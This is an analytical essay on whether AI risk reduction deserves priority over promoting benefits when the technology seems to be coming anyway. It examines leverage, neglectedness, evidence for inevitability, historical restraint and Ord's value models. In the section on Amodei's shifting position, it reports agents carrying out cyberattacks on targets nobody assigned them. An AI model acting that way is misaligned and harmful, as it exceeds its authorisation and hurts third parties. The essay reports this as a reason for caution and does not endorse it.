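# Reducing Risks or Promoting Benefits When a Technology Is Coming Anyway: Neglectedness and Leverage

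## The argument for putting risk reduction first

Most powerful technologies do both good and harm. People who want a new one to turn out well can promote its benefits, making the good effects larger, earlier or more widely shared, or they can reduce its risks, making the harm less likely or less severe. Governments, foundations and researchers have limited money and labour, so they have to decide how much goes to each. On one view, risk reduction should come first if the technology will arrive whatever any of them does, because companies and their customers will bring about most of the benefits without help. People have reasoned this way about nanotechnology and biotechnology, and in recent years mostly about artificial intelligence.

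The best-known recent statement of this argument is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay describes at length what very capable AI might do for medicine, poverty and government, but it first explains why he and his company had talked mostly about risks and would continue to do so. His first reason was to "maximize leverage". The basic development of AI and "many (not all) of its benefits" seemed to him inevitable, "unless the risks derail everything", because powerful market forces were behind them. He considered the risks "not predetermined" and thought people's actions could greatly change how likely they were.

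He gave three other reasons, which concern how talk about benefits sounds to an audience and what it does to the speaker. An AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist, and he thinks too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul. Leaders who talk as if they will personally bring about a new world are grandiose. Accounts of a radically better future often include uploaded minds and space travel, so listeners stop taking them seriously. These three reasons would hold even if the benefits of AI needed a great deal of help, and of all his reasons, only leverage helps a foundation decide what to fund.

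Even Amodei's passage on leverage is about what to talk about. Applying it to decisions about what to fund, research or regulate is a natural extension, but it goes beyond what he said. He also did not treat leverage as decisive in his own case, since he went on to publish a very long essay about benefits, arguing that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them.

### The argument in steps

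Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Somebody will develop the technology, whatever any single actor does.
2. Most of its benefits will come with it, because people will pay for them.
3. The risks are not settled: the harm could turn out large or small.
4. Effort can change how large the risks are.
5. Therefore one more unit of effort does more good on reducing risks than on promoting benefits.

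Whether somebody will develop the technology, whether its risks are still unsettled, and whether effort can change them are all empirical questions, and the answers are matters of degree. The last two are easy to confuse, but an outcome can be unsettled even when nobody can influence it. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that whether a criminal can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. He also wrote that whether people lose control of a system depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Effort might improve any of these, but how much a given effort would achieve is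 a harder question.

The claim about benefits is mostly empirical, but what counts as "most" of the benefits depends on a value judgement. Markets deliver nearly all the benefits, almost by definition, if benefits are measured by what customers will pay for them. But someone who counts lives saved, and counts them equally wherever people live, may get a different answer about a cure that reaches rich countries first.

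The conclusion depends more heavily on values, and it does not follow from the four premises above without two further assumptions. The first is that other people will not reduce the risks anyway. Market forces do reduce some risks, because customers avoid products that hurt them, but they do least where the harm falls on people who neither buy nor sell the product, which economists call an externality. The second is that the reduction in risk is worth more than the benefit the same effort would have produced. Judging this means weighing patients who are ill now against future generations, and a near-certain modest gain against a small chance of avoiding an enormous loss. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about where the next unit of effort should go.

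Amodei qualifies this argument in two ways. The phrase "many (not all)" limits his claim about benefits. Later in the same essay, he writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace, and he calls very fast growth in poor countries a "dream scenario" that will not happen by default. By his own account, the second premise is false for these benefits, so the argument gives no reason to rank work on them below work on risks.

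The clause "unless the risks derail everything" makes the benefits conditional on avoiding disaster, so anyone who lowers the chance of disaster also raises the chance that the cures arrive. Even a person who cared only about the cures would have a reason to work on risks. This is a strong consideration, but it covers only risks large enough to stop the benefits. Widespread fraud, for instance, could do serious harm without delaying medical research.

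### Amodei's interest, and how his position has moved

Amodei runs a company that builds AI. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a risk. Quartz described the essay's warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". When he called for slower progress that September, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* pointed out that his company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

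This interest bears especially on the first premise, which is convenient for anyone who builds AI. That January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". If so, a company adds little to the danger by taking part. The premise may still be true, but its convenience is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake. Amodei's position also affects what he can usefully do, because a firm that sells AI already spreads many of the benefits through its ordinary business. It may well do the most good by directing its spare effort at reducing risks. It is far from clear that the same is true of a hospital system or an aid agency.

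Amodei's view of what is inevitable has also changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He allowed only a slight slowdown, which would be possible for democracies if they denied advanced chips to authoritarian states. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was asking the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had told them to attack. In the November sequel, he still calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants developers to slow AI development as well as steer it. He also concedes that a safety-minded company that leads the field accelerates it.

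The claim that powerful AI will arrive still holds, but people can do more about the date than the argument assumed. In the 2024 version, people could work on the risks while markets handled the rest. This division is harder to maintain when slowing down is one way to reduce risk, because it also delays some of the benefits.

### Older versions of the idea

More than twenty years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology that has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or large factories. He thought they could still affect how fast various technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*: holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial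 ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, this meant pushing ahead with vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

A vaccine is both a product that people want and a defence against catastrophe, so it is hard to classify as only a benefit or only a safety measure. Bostrom's scheme covers such cases because it sorts technologies by their effect on danger. A funder who sorted projects strictly into "benefits" and "safety" might leave the vaccine to the market and get less of it than safety required.

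Bostrom also argued that it would be better to get superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, early. It had dangers of its own, but humanity would have to face them "at some point no matter what", and having it sooner would help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. He thus treated inevitability as a reason to hurry. The premise that a technology is coming anyway therefore cannot settle the matter alone. One also needs a view about whether an earlier arrival makes the total danger larger or smaller.

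In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a ship to draw a related contrast in the Cold Takes post *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*. Rowing means helping the ship reach its current destination faster, by advancing science, technology and economic growth. Steering means navigating to a better destination, by anticipating what lies ahead and acting on it. These don't correspond exactly to promoting benefits and reducing risks, because steering includes pursuing good outcomes as well as avoiding bad ones, and Karnofsky puts sharing benefits with people who would otherwise miss them under "equity". He thinks rowing has made life better for the vast majority of people over the last two centuries. But he favours more steering now, despite its unimpressive record, because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are visible far enough ahead to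 prepare for. Unlike Amodei's reason, this one would hold even if the benefits of AI were in doubt.

### Neglectedness and leverage

A school fair can illustrate four terms that recur in these debates. Suppose the fair will take place on Saturday whatever any one parent does. Forty parents have promised to bake cakes, but nobody has offered to watch the road crossing outside the gate. One more parent has a free afternoon and could help.

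If she bakes, her cakes will sell for £30. But visitors can eat only so much, and they would otherwise have spent £25 of that on other people's cakes. Her *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with her effort and what would have happened without it, is £5. *Marginal impact* is the good that one more unit of money or labour does, given what others are already putting in. The first baker's afternoon may have raised £60 and the forty-first raises £5, so the average over all the bakers would overstate what her baking adds.

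*Neglectedness* is how few resources a problem already receives. Baking has forty people and the crossing has none, but this count doesn't show which job deserves more. *Leverage* is how much an outcome changes per unit of effort, after subtracting what others would have done anyway. An afternoon at the crossing might lower the chance of an accident a good deal, but it changes very little if a teacher would have noticed the gap and stepped in. Even knowing all this, the parent still has to judge how £5 for the school compares with a slightly smaller chance that a car hits a child.

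Neglect is often a sign of leverage, because the first people to work on a problem can take the easiest and most useful jobs. But some neglected problems offer no leverage. Nobody at the school is working to stop it raining on Saturday, and the parent should ignore this problem too, because she cannot change the weather.

Bostrom gives a cosmic example of this. A change in the state of empty space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could in theory reach the Earth and destroy it at any moment, and more money for prevention would achieve nothing. He also considers an asteroid impact very unlikely, but he recommends more funding for the organisations that map nearby objects, because people who spotted an asteroid in time would have a good chance of diverting it. His general rule is that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make it significantly more or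 less probable. Accordingly, the formulas that researchers use to rank problems treat neglectedness as only one factor among several.

A crowded field can still offer a lot of leverage to someone who brings what it lacks. Amodei explains marginal returns with the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once the planes have run out, hiring more pilots does little good, but a few extra planes would put many idle pilots to work. Nobody could learn this from the air force's total spending.

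Leverage also changes over time. Karnofsky compares much of the past to being "out on the open sea", where people could see too little of what lay ahead for steering to be worth much, however few were attempting it. Amodei similarly thinks the proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them for such dangers felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that in 2026 researchers could learn so much from the current models that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible for technical research. But he also wants the time so that the public can deliberate about how to use AI, and people could have started that in 2023 without waiting for better models.

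## How to judge whether a technology will arrive anyway

People who call a technology inevitable can mean that somebody will develop it eventually, that it will arrive by about a certain date, or that it will take a particular form. They may be right about one of these and wrong about another. Once engineers could build small cooling machines, somebody was very likely to sell household refrigerators. But according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, our refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because the electric power industry swayed consumers decades ago.

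The argument for putting risk reduction first rests only on the claim that somebody will develop the technology. Even then, people still have a great deal to decide if the date could move by ten years or the technology could come in a safer or more dangerous version.

### Independent inventors

If several people invented a technology independently, that is good evidence that it would have come anyway. Agriculture is a very clear case because, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, it arose independently in at least five parts of the world. If the first farmers had kept hunting and gathering, others would have farmed later. Ord calls such a change overdetermined and notes that whoever causes it only brings forward its date. The phonetic alphabet, by contrast, appeared only once. Scholars still debate whether an industrial revolution would have happened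 if it had not started in the way it did.

More recent inventions often had two independent inventors. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) collect several examples in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for their company Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay also quotes the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and called discoveries made only once "the residual cases, requiring special explanation".

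When two people invent the same thing, the more independently they worked, the stronger the evidence that it would have arrived anyway. Bell and Gray lived in the same country and drew on the same earlier discoveries, so their near-tie shows that someone would have invented the telephone without Bell, but not that it would have arrived if their country had been determined to do without it. The separate origins of farming are stronger evidence, because no early society could have stopped the others from developing it. Nobody can get such evidence about AI, since researchers everywhere read the same papers. But the connections that make today's inventors less independent also let governments watch one another and make agreements, which the first farmers could not do.

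Lists of double inventions also leave out feasible technologies that nobody invented, so they can't show how many of these there are. They do help to estimate how likely a second inventor was, given that there was a first.

### Rewards, rivals and barriers

For a technology that does not exist yet, one has to look at who would want to build it and what stands in their way, since there are no independent inventions of it to count. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, broadly the view that technology follows its own course and carries society along. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a long dispute about this view. Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s treated technology almost as an agent. A later generation of historians studied particular inventions closely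 and found only people with ideas and interests making decisions.

Dafoe thinks the later historians were right about the details but wrong to dismiss the larger pattern. Similarly, someone who studies how wind and thrown stones make waves will not discover the tides, and would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water rises with the Moon. Dafoe attributes the larger pattern to military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology as long as everyone else does, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or gradually lose resources to that group. In one of his examples, Britain kept small power stations under local control until they became too expensive, then moved to a national grid.

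On this account, the most important thing to find out is how large a commercial and military reward the builders expect. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that no economic force pushes people to build a machine that would ruin its owner. If an AI system would probably destroy the world as soon as somebody used it, she argues, its design should be abandoned like other useless inventions, although somebody might still build it by mistake. This is right, but a builder may discount a danger that lies years ahead or falls mostly on other people. Competition then still pushes builders to go ahead, even if the technology is bad for humanity as a whole.

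The number of capable actors also matters. If ten companies decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of deciding not to build something, the chance that all ten refrain is about 35%. With fifty companies, it falls to about 0.5%. So a technology can be nearly certain to arrive even when almost everyone who could build it is reluctant. The calculation changes if the companies can decide together, and then much depends on whether each can check what the others are doing.

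A high cost of entry tends to delay the second and third developers of a technology without keeping them out for good. In May 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing facilities to train future AI systems. Few organisations can spend that much. But the same amount of computing gets cheaper each year, and Dafoe points out that once it is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment.

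A ban is more likely to hold if violations are easy to detect. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but according to Barnett and colleagues, these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. A finished AI model is also a file that people can copy, but the computing facilities that train the largest models would be much easier for inspectors to find, because they need enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. So a government that wanted to limit AI would probably have a better chance before a developer released a model than afterwards.

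### The date and the form

Near-ties between inventors also help us estimate when a technology would have arrived. The engineers Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, about a month apart. If either had given up, the world would probably have had jet engines at about the same time. But other inventions came very late even though people badly needed them. Grace's example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930.

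The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives an even more extreme case in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). People had been weaving for some five thousand years before somebody introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Nothing physical seems to have held it up. Other technologies face a bottleneck that many people are waiting to see clear. Dafoe puts AI in this group. Researchers had the main ideas about training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and he thinks somebody would soon have made the breakthrough once it was. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

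Two years is a short wait, which suggests that few obvious opportunities in AI now go unused for a decade. But the bottleneck depends partly on what people choose to fund and manufacture. Maas suggests that neural networks may have arrived decades late because early hardware and money favoured a rival approach, in which programmers wrote rules and symbols by hand. If so, their timing depended on those choices as well as on when computing became cheap enough.

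People argue most about the form a technology will take. Maas says that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and lost it because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. Dafoe is suspicious of such explanations. He thinks the form that won was usually the more practical one, and that investing early in another would often have changed little. He seems to be right about electric cars, since drivers who wanted to tour had a practical reason to care about range.

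Safety features may be easier to influence than the basic design. In Dafoe's example, people could have invented the seat belt before the car and had it ready when cars spread, and he thinks the whole field of AI safety rests on a similar hope. He also explains why redirecting a technology is hard. Someone has to see two workable routes where others see one or none, even though markets pay very well for such knowledge. They then have to predict the consequences of each route, including the later inventions it will lead to. These difficulties are more discouraging for people who hope to redirect a whole technology than for those who want to add a safety feature to one that everyone can already see coming.

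### The case that the course is fixed

In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues make the boldest recent argument for inevitability. They claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone now chooses. They reject Karnofsky's comparison of humanity to a ship that people can row or steer, and compare it instead to a stream running down into a valley, where people can put up barriers but only delay the water.

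They also cite civilisations that developed apart as evidence that most problems have only one efficient solution, which any society will eventually find. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their ancestors and his had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, the number zero, monarchs, tax officials and standing armies.

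They then consider technologies that people seem to have refused. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do much the same job. A fair test needs a technology with no good substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. They conclude that when a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, people may delay or regulate it but cannot forgo it. They apply this to AI, arguing that it could in principle do any task, so a country that refused it would fall far behind.

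The authors apply the same argument to the form AI will take. They expect that in nearly every job, machines that replace workers will outcompete the tools some people hope for, which would help workers without replacing them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

This argument is strong on whether a technology will arrive. It identifies a condition, that the technology offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else can provide, and AI seems to meet it. The argument is much weaker on what form the technology will take, because the similarities it relies on are so broad. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had armies and cities, but the Spanish also had guns and ships that could cross the Atlantic. For people living in 1519, this difference mattered more than the similarities.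 Nuclear weapons did arrive, but Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and states abandoned most of them. That most of these governments went without the bomb must have made a large difference to the danger.

*Human agency at stake*, a reply to the essay, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its outcomes are. Amodei's argument for risk reduction needs a similar distinction, because it holds only if AI's arrival is nearly fixed and people can still change the risks. If every technology arrived in roughly the same way whatever people did, nobody could make AI much safer, and work on its risks would be as futile as trying to stop it.

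The authors are also less fatalistic about dates than the image of the stream suggests. They urge readers to speed up automation because it could bring medical cures for people alive today. This advice makes sense only if people can change the date, and those who can bring it forward can presumably also help delay it.

### Two technologies that people gave up

Dafoe looked for a society that had given up a powerful technology and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 200 to 250 years. By his account, Japan had firearms when their rule began, but the government gathered everyone who could make them in one place and paid them not to, until the skill was lost. This lasted until 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to force Japan to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and said he would return the next year with more ships. After about fifteen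 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

Japan could give up guns because its rulers could find the few people who made them, and because the sea kept rivals away. Its rulers could not control what people did in Europe and America, so the case supports the view that one country cannot prevent a technology from arriving in the world. It also shows that a delay can last two centuries, long enough that the policy worked for most people who lived under the shoguns. Grace complains that people who think about AI tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do with the time.

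Human cloning is a different kind of case because many countries have held back at once. Grace says that, as far as she knows, they have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, although they never explicitly agreed to hold back and could have become more competitive by going ahead. A man in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies went to prison. Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but they answer that a cloning programme would take decades or even centuries to give a country much advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

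This is a good answer, and it limits what we can learn about AI from cloning, because people already pay for AI. Even so, shared disapproval can apparently hold back a technology when nobody expects to gain much from it soon. Without a treaty, many governments have declined to pursue a technology that might eventually have made them stronger, and at least one punished a scientist who defied the consensus.

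AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, keeps a list of other candidates it calls "resisted technological temptations", in which people held back from something profitable because of harm to others or ethical concerns. It estimates that deliberately cooling the climate could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and says that opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited the necessary experiments. Korzekwa (2023) explains in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the group studies hesitation and caution as well as outright refusal. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but says many of them need much more investigation.

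Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that states planned but never built are mostly forgotten. One example is a bomb with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Looking back, it is easy to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, even if the real reason for dropping it was risk or public pressure. It is just as easy to mistake other reasons for restraint, since many projects were dropped because they were too expensive, and Maas admits that the motives are often hard to establish. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* goes too far when it says such examples prove that "inevitable" is a choice. They show that people have chosen in some cases, and those cases differ a good deal from AI.

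In Verfassungsblog, Maas lists features that seem to have helped restrain technologies in the past: development was expected to be long and uncertain with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution was in charge, or the public disliked the technology. He considers all of these absent or weaker in AI. The lack of profitable uses along the way is probably the most important feature, because a developer that can sell every intermediate model has the money and the motive to build the next one.

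### Who gains from believing it

Critics of inevitability claims often question the motives of the people who make them. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, answered it in *Technocalvinism*, which opens with a line attributed to Albert Camus about people who lack courage and find a philosophy to justify it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit guesses that people who stake their careers, fortunes and status on replacing human labour will work hard not to see that they have a choice. MIT Technology Review says that predicting the inevitable brings lecture fees and book contracts, and that listeners find it comforting to think the future is already decided.

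Even if all this is true, the technology may still be coming. A motive for believing something is a reason to give the believer's word less weight, as with Amodei and the first premise, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from Hall and Héroult or from the five origins of farming. The critics also have a motive, because people like to think their own campaign could change history.

Pi (2025) argues in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* that treating artificial general intelligence, or AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, as unavoidable "functions as a self-fulfilling prophecy". She points out that experts disagree widely about whether and when it will come. This gives her argument little support, because most of the disagreement is about how hard the technology is to build, and a technology that is hard to build could still be impossible to stop.

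The belief that a technology is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that two companies would each rather stop than build a dangerous system, but would rather build it than be beaten to it. Both will stop if each expects the other to stop, and both will build if each expects the other to build. Either expectation turns out to be correct, so the fact that both are building does not show that they had to. Expectations have this effect only if fear of the rival is the main reason for building. A company that would make a fortune by building alone will go ahead whatever it expects of others. Treating a technology as avoidable also may not keep it away if outsiders have it. The Japanese government acted for two centuries as if guns were avoidable, but Commodore Perry still arrived with American warships in 1853.

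Amodei applies this reasoning to an AI disaster but not to the arrival of powerful AI. In a January 2026 essay, he described the belief that AI must end in disaster as both false and self-fulfilling, but he also called humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". He doesn't explain why believing that disaster is inevitable could bring it about, while believing that powerful AI is inevitable has no effect on whether it arrives.

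### The calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to asking the industry to slow down. This is evidence that the timing of AI might be changeable, since he might not have asked if he expected every competitor to ignore him. But his request doesn't show that the companies will slow down, let alone that they could give AI up.

Governments could require companies to slow down. In January Amodei wrote that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions, and that some American policymakers denied there were any risks. While that remains true, a slowdown depends on companies agreeing to it, and each company that agrees has to worry about those that don't. Amodei also thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, if there were better evidence of a specific and imminent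 danger. Such evidence might change the politics quickly.

Companies' past spending is harder to undo. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, wrote that because of the investment in computing facilities, "some amount of future progress is already locked in". This is reasonable for the next few models, which companies will train in buildings that exist or are under construction. The investment is much weaker evidence about models that would need facilities nobody has yet paid for. Computing facilities can run safety experiments as well as train larger models, so the spending does not determine how people will use the facilities.

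A slowdown can affect whether a technology arrives at all, but only in certain circumstances. If developers stop for six months and then resume, they delay the technology by at most six months. If they agree to resume only after meeting a safety standard, and nobody ever finds a way to meet it, the pause becomes permanent. Whether such a pause prevents the technology from arriving depends on how strictly people enforce the standard and whether anyone outside the agreement can continue development.

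### What a small chance of "never" is worth

Calling a technology or a benefit inevitable often hides a small doubt, which can be worth more than everything else in the calculation. Suppose a new treatment does an amount of good *B* each year for *T* years, until something better replaces it. Somebody is deciding whether to work on it. There is a probability *q* that without this effort the treatment would never come. Otherwise it would come anyway, and the effort brings it forward by *d* years. If the effort succeeds, its expected value is

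*qBT* + (1 − *q*)*Bd*

The first part is the chance that the effort was essential, multiplied by all the good the treatment will ever do. The second is the chance that the treatment was coming anyway, multiplied by the good it does in the extra time.

Let *B* be 1, *T* be 50 years and *d* be one month. If the treatment is certain to come, *q* is 0 and the effort is worth one twelfth, or about 0.08. If there is a 5% chance that it would never have come, the first part is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and the second is 0.95 × 1/12, or about 0.08. The total is about 2.6, roughly 31 times the value when the treatment is certain to come. A person who is 95% sure that a treatment is coming anyway, and who rounds this up to certainty, therefore leaves nearly all the value of working on it out of the estimate.

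| Chance it would never come (*q*) | Brought forward by 1 month | By 1 year | By 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 10.8 | 18.0 |

When *d* is one month, the two parts are equal at a *q* of about 1 in 600, so the month matters more than the doubt only if we are more than 99.8% confident that the technology will arrive. When *d* is ten years, as with the delay over penicillin, the doubt adds comparatively little because bringing the treatment forward is already worth a great deal. An inevitable benefit may therefore be well worth working on if it would otherwise come slowly.

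Nobody can measure a *q* of 5%, or reliably tell it from 0.5%. The value also differs from one effort to another. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so the next engineer to join the field cannot plausibly claim a 5% chance that AI would never arrive without her. Someone developing a drug for a disease that only poor people catch might claim a much higher chance. The tests of inevitability are useful here mainly for telling such cases apart, since a large reward and many capable rivals lower *q* and shorten *d*.

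The same sum applies to harm. A company that says others would build a dangerous system "nearly as fast" is claiming that its own *q* is close to 0 and its *d* is short, and so that it adds very little to the danger. If there is a 5% chance that the rest of the industry would have held back without it, its share of the expected harm is 31 times as large in the example above. (An earlier arrival can also change how long the benefits or harms last, which affects the value of moving a date.)

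### Delaying or forgoing the technology

People can promote a technology's benefits or reduce its risks even if it is certain to arrive. If its arrival is uncertain, they can also try to do without it. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed this in 2000 under the name "relinquishment", which he thought was the only realistic protection against the most dangerous new technologies. Even when people are confident that a technology will arrive eventually, they can still try to delay it.

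Grace lists many ordinary ways to slow AI. Researchers can work on something else, funders can move their money, companies can agree in advance on when to pause, and governments can limit the supply of computing power. She objects to thinking of a slowdown only as sabotage or a treaty that every country must sign. People often refrain from something because it carries a stigma or because they understand it would hurt them.

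Restraint has its own drawbacks. Most of the technology's benefits come later or not at all, and restraint has sometimes been deadly. Grace says that the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. If only the more careful developers slow down, the less careful ones may gain on them. Maas treats restraint as a backup to have ready in case people come to think that safe AI is extremely unlikely.

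Grace's main complaint is that people worried about AI spent years trying to solve the technical problem of making it safe, despite the difficulty, but dismissed proposals to slow it down because that would be hard. A 2% chance of arranging a useful delay may be better or worse than a 2% chance of a technical breakthrough, depending on what each would achieve. A funder who rounds only the first chance down to zero has ruled out delay without making that comparison.

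## What an earlier benefit and a lower risk are worth

Bringing a cure forward by a month and making a catastrophe slightly less likely do different kinds of good, so comparing them requires a common measure. Ord proposes one in his chapter on humanity's long-term trajectory in *Essays on longtermism* (2025). He graphs the value per year of everything in human life against time.

The graph works with different ideas of value. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve at any moment is people's happiness minus their suffering. Someone else might subtract something for inequality, or add something for knowledge and art. The area under the curve from now until humanity ends is the total value of the future, V, which equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. An action is worth the area it adds under the curve.

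### Bringing everything forward

Ord calls a change an *advancement* if it shifts the whole curve earlier by a short time, δt, so that people reach every later stage of history that much sooner. Real projects advance some things more than others, but the value of a pure advancement is simple enough to calculate. It depends on whether humanity's end comes earlier too.

Suppose it does not, because humanity lasts until some outside event such as the death of the Sun. Let v_now be the value per year today and v_end the value per year just before the end.

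1. Divide the area under the original curve into a thin slice A, which covers the next δt years, and the rest, B. The original future is worth A + B.
2. After an advancement, people skip A and start at the beginning of B. They finish B δt years before the end date, and live through an extra slice, C, at roughly the final level. The new future is worth B + C.
3. The difference is (B + C) − (A + B), which is C − A.
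4. Because δt is short, each slice is nearly a rectangle. A is about v_now × δt, and C is about v_end × δt.

The advancement is therefore worth about (v_end − v_now)δt. In effect, people swap a time δt at today's level for the same time at the final level. If value changes by less than 5% a year, each rectangle is within 5% of the true slice for advancements of up to a year.

Now suppose the end date also comes earlier. This would happen if humanity were going to destroy itself soon after inventing a particular technology, since faster progress would also bring that invention forward. People still skip A, but they never get C. The new future is worth only B, so the change is −A, or about −v_now × δt. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord compares this to an album whose songs keep getting better. A listener who skips an early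 track reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song overall.

Take a world in which v_now is 1, v_end is 10 and δt is 0.01 years, a little under four days. With a fixed end date, the advancement is worth (10 − 1) × 0.01 = 0.09. If the end date moves too, it is worth −0.01. (The loss becomes a gain if v_now is negative, as it would be for someone who thinks that the suffering on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives. Such a person should be glad to skip the present.)

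### Lowering the risk of losing everything

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential. In Ord's simple model of near-term risk, either the catastrophe happens now and leaves a future worth almost nothing, or it doesn't and the future is worth V. An effort that lowers the chance of catastrophe by δp is then worth δp × V.

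The value of lowering the risk, unlike the value of an advancement, depends on how long the future lasts. If the future is a thousand times as long and the average year is just as good, V is a thousand times as large, and so is the value of lowering the risk. The advancement is worth no more than before, because B is part of both futures and cancels out. People skip one slice at the start and gain at most one at the end, whether B lasts a century or a billion years. A longer future makes an advancement more valuable only if life at the end of it is also better.

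If the average value per year in the example is 5, the advancement and the risk reduction compare as follows.

| Length of the future | Total value, V | Cut in risk worth as much as the advancement (0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 500 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 years | 50,000 | 1.8 in 1 million |
| 1 million years | 5 million | 1.8 in 100 million |

The advancement also has value only if humanity survives, but this hardly affects the comparison. If the chance of survival is 80%, the advancement's expected value falls from 0.09 to 0.072, and the cut in risk that would be worth as much over a 100-year future falls to about 1.4 in 10,000.

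For a future of a million years, the lifespan of a typical species, Ord finds that advancing everything by a year would be about as important as improving humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. He thinks improving the chance of survival is much more achievable, since advancing everything by a year might take roughly a year's work by everyone alive. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about what people can achieve, which the formulas cannot confirm. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is also far too small to measure, so a project could easily claim it without having achieved it.

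An advancement could still be worth more than a reduction in risk if life at the end were far better than the average. The clearest case is exponential growth. If value rises by 2% a year until the end, a one-year advancement makes every future year about 2% better, so it adds about 2% of V however long the future lasts. Ord doubts that value could grow like this for very long, even though economies have done so for a few centuries. He suggests that people spreading through space might gain resources in proportion to the cube of elapsed time. If value grew the same way, a one-year advancement in a million-year future would add only about four millionths of V.

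### Bostrom on the cost of delay

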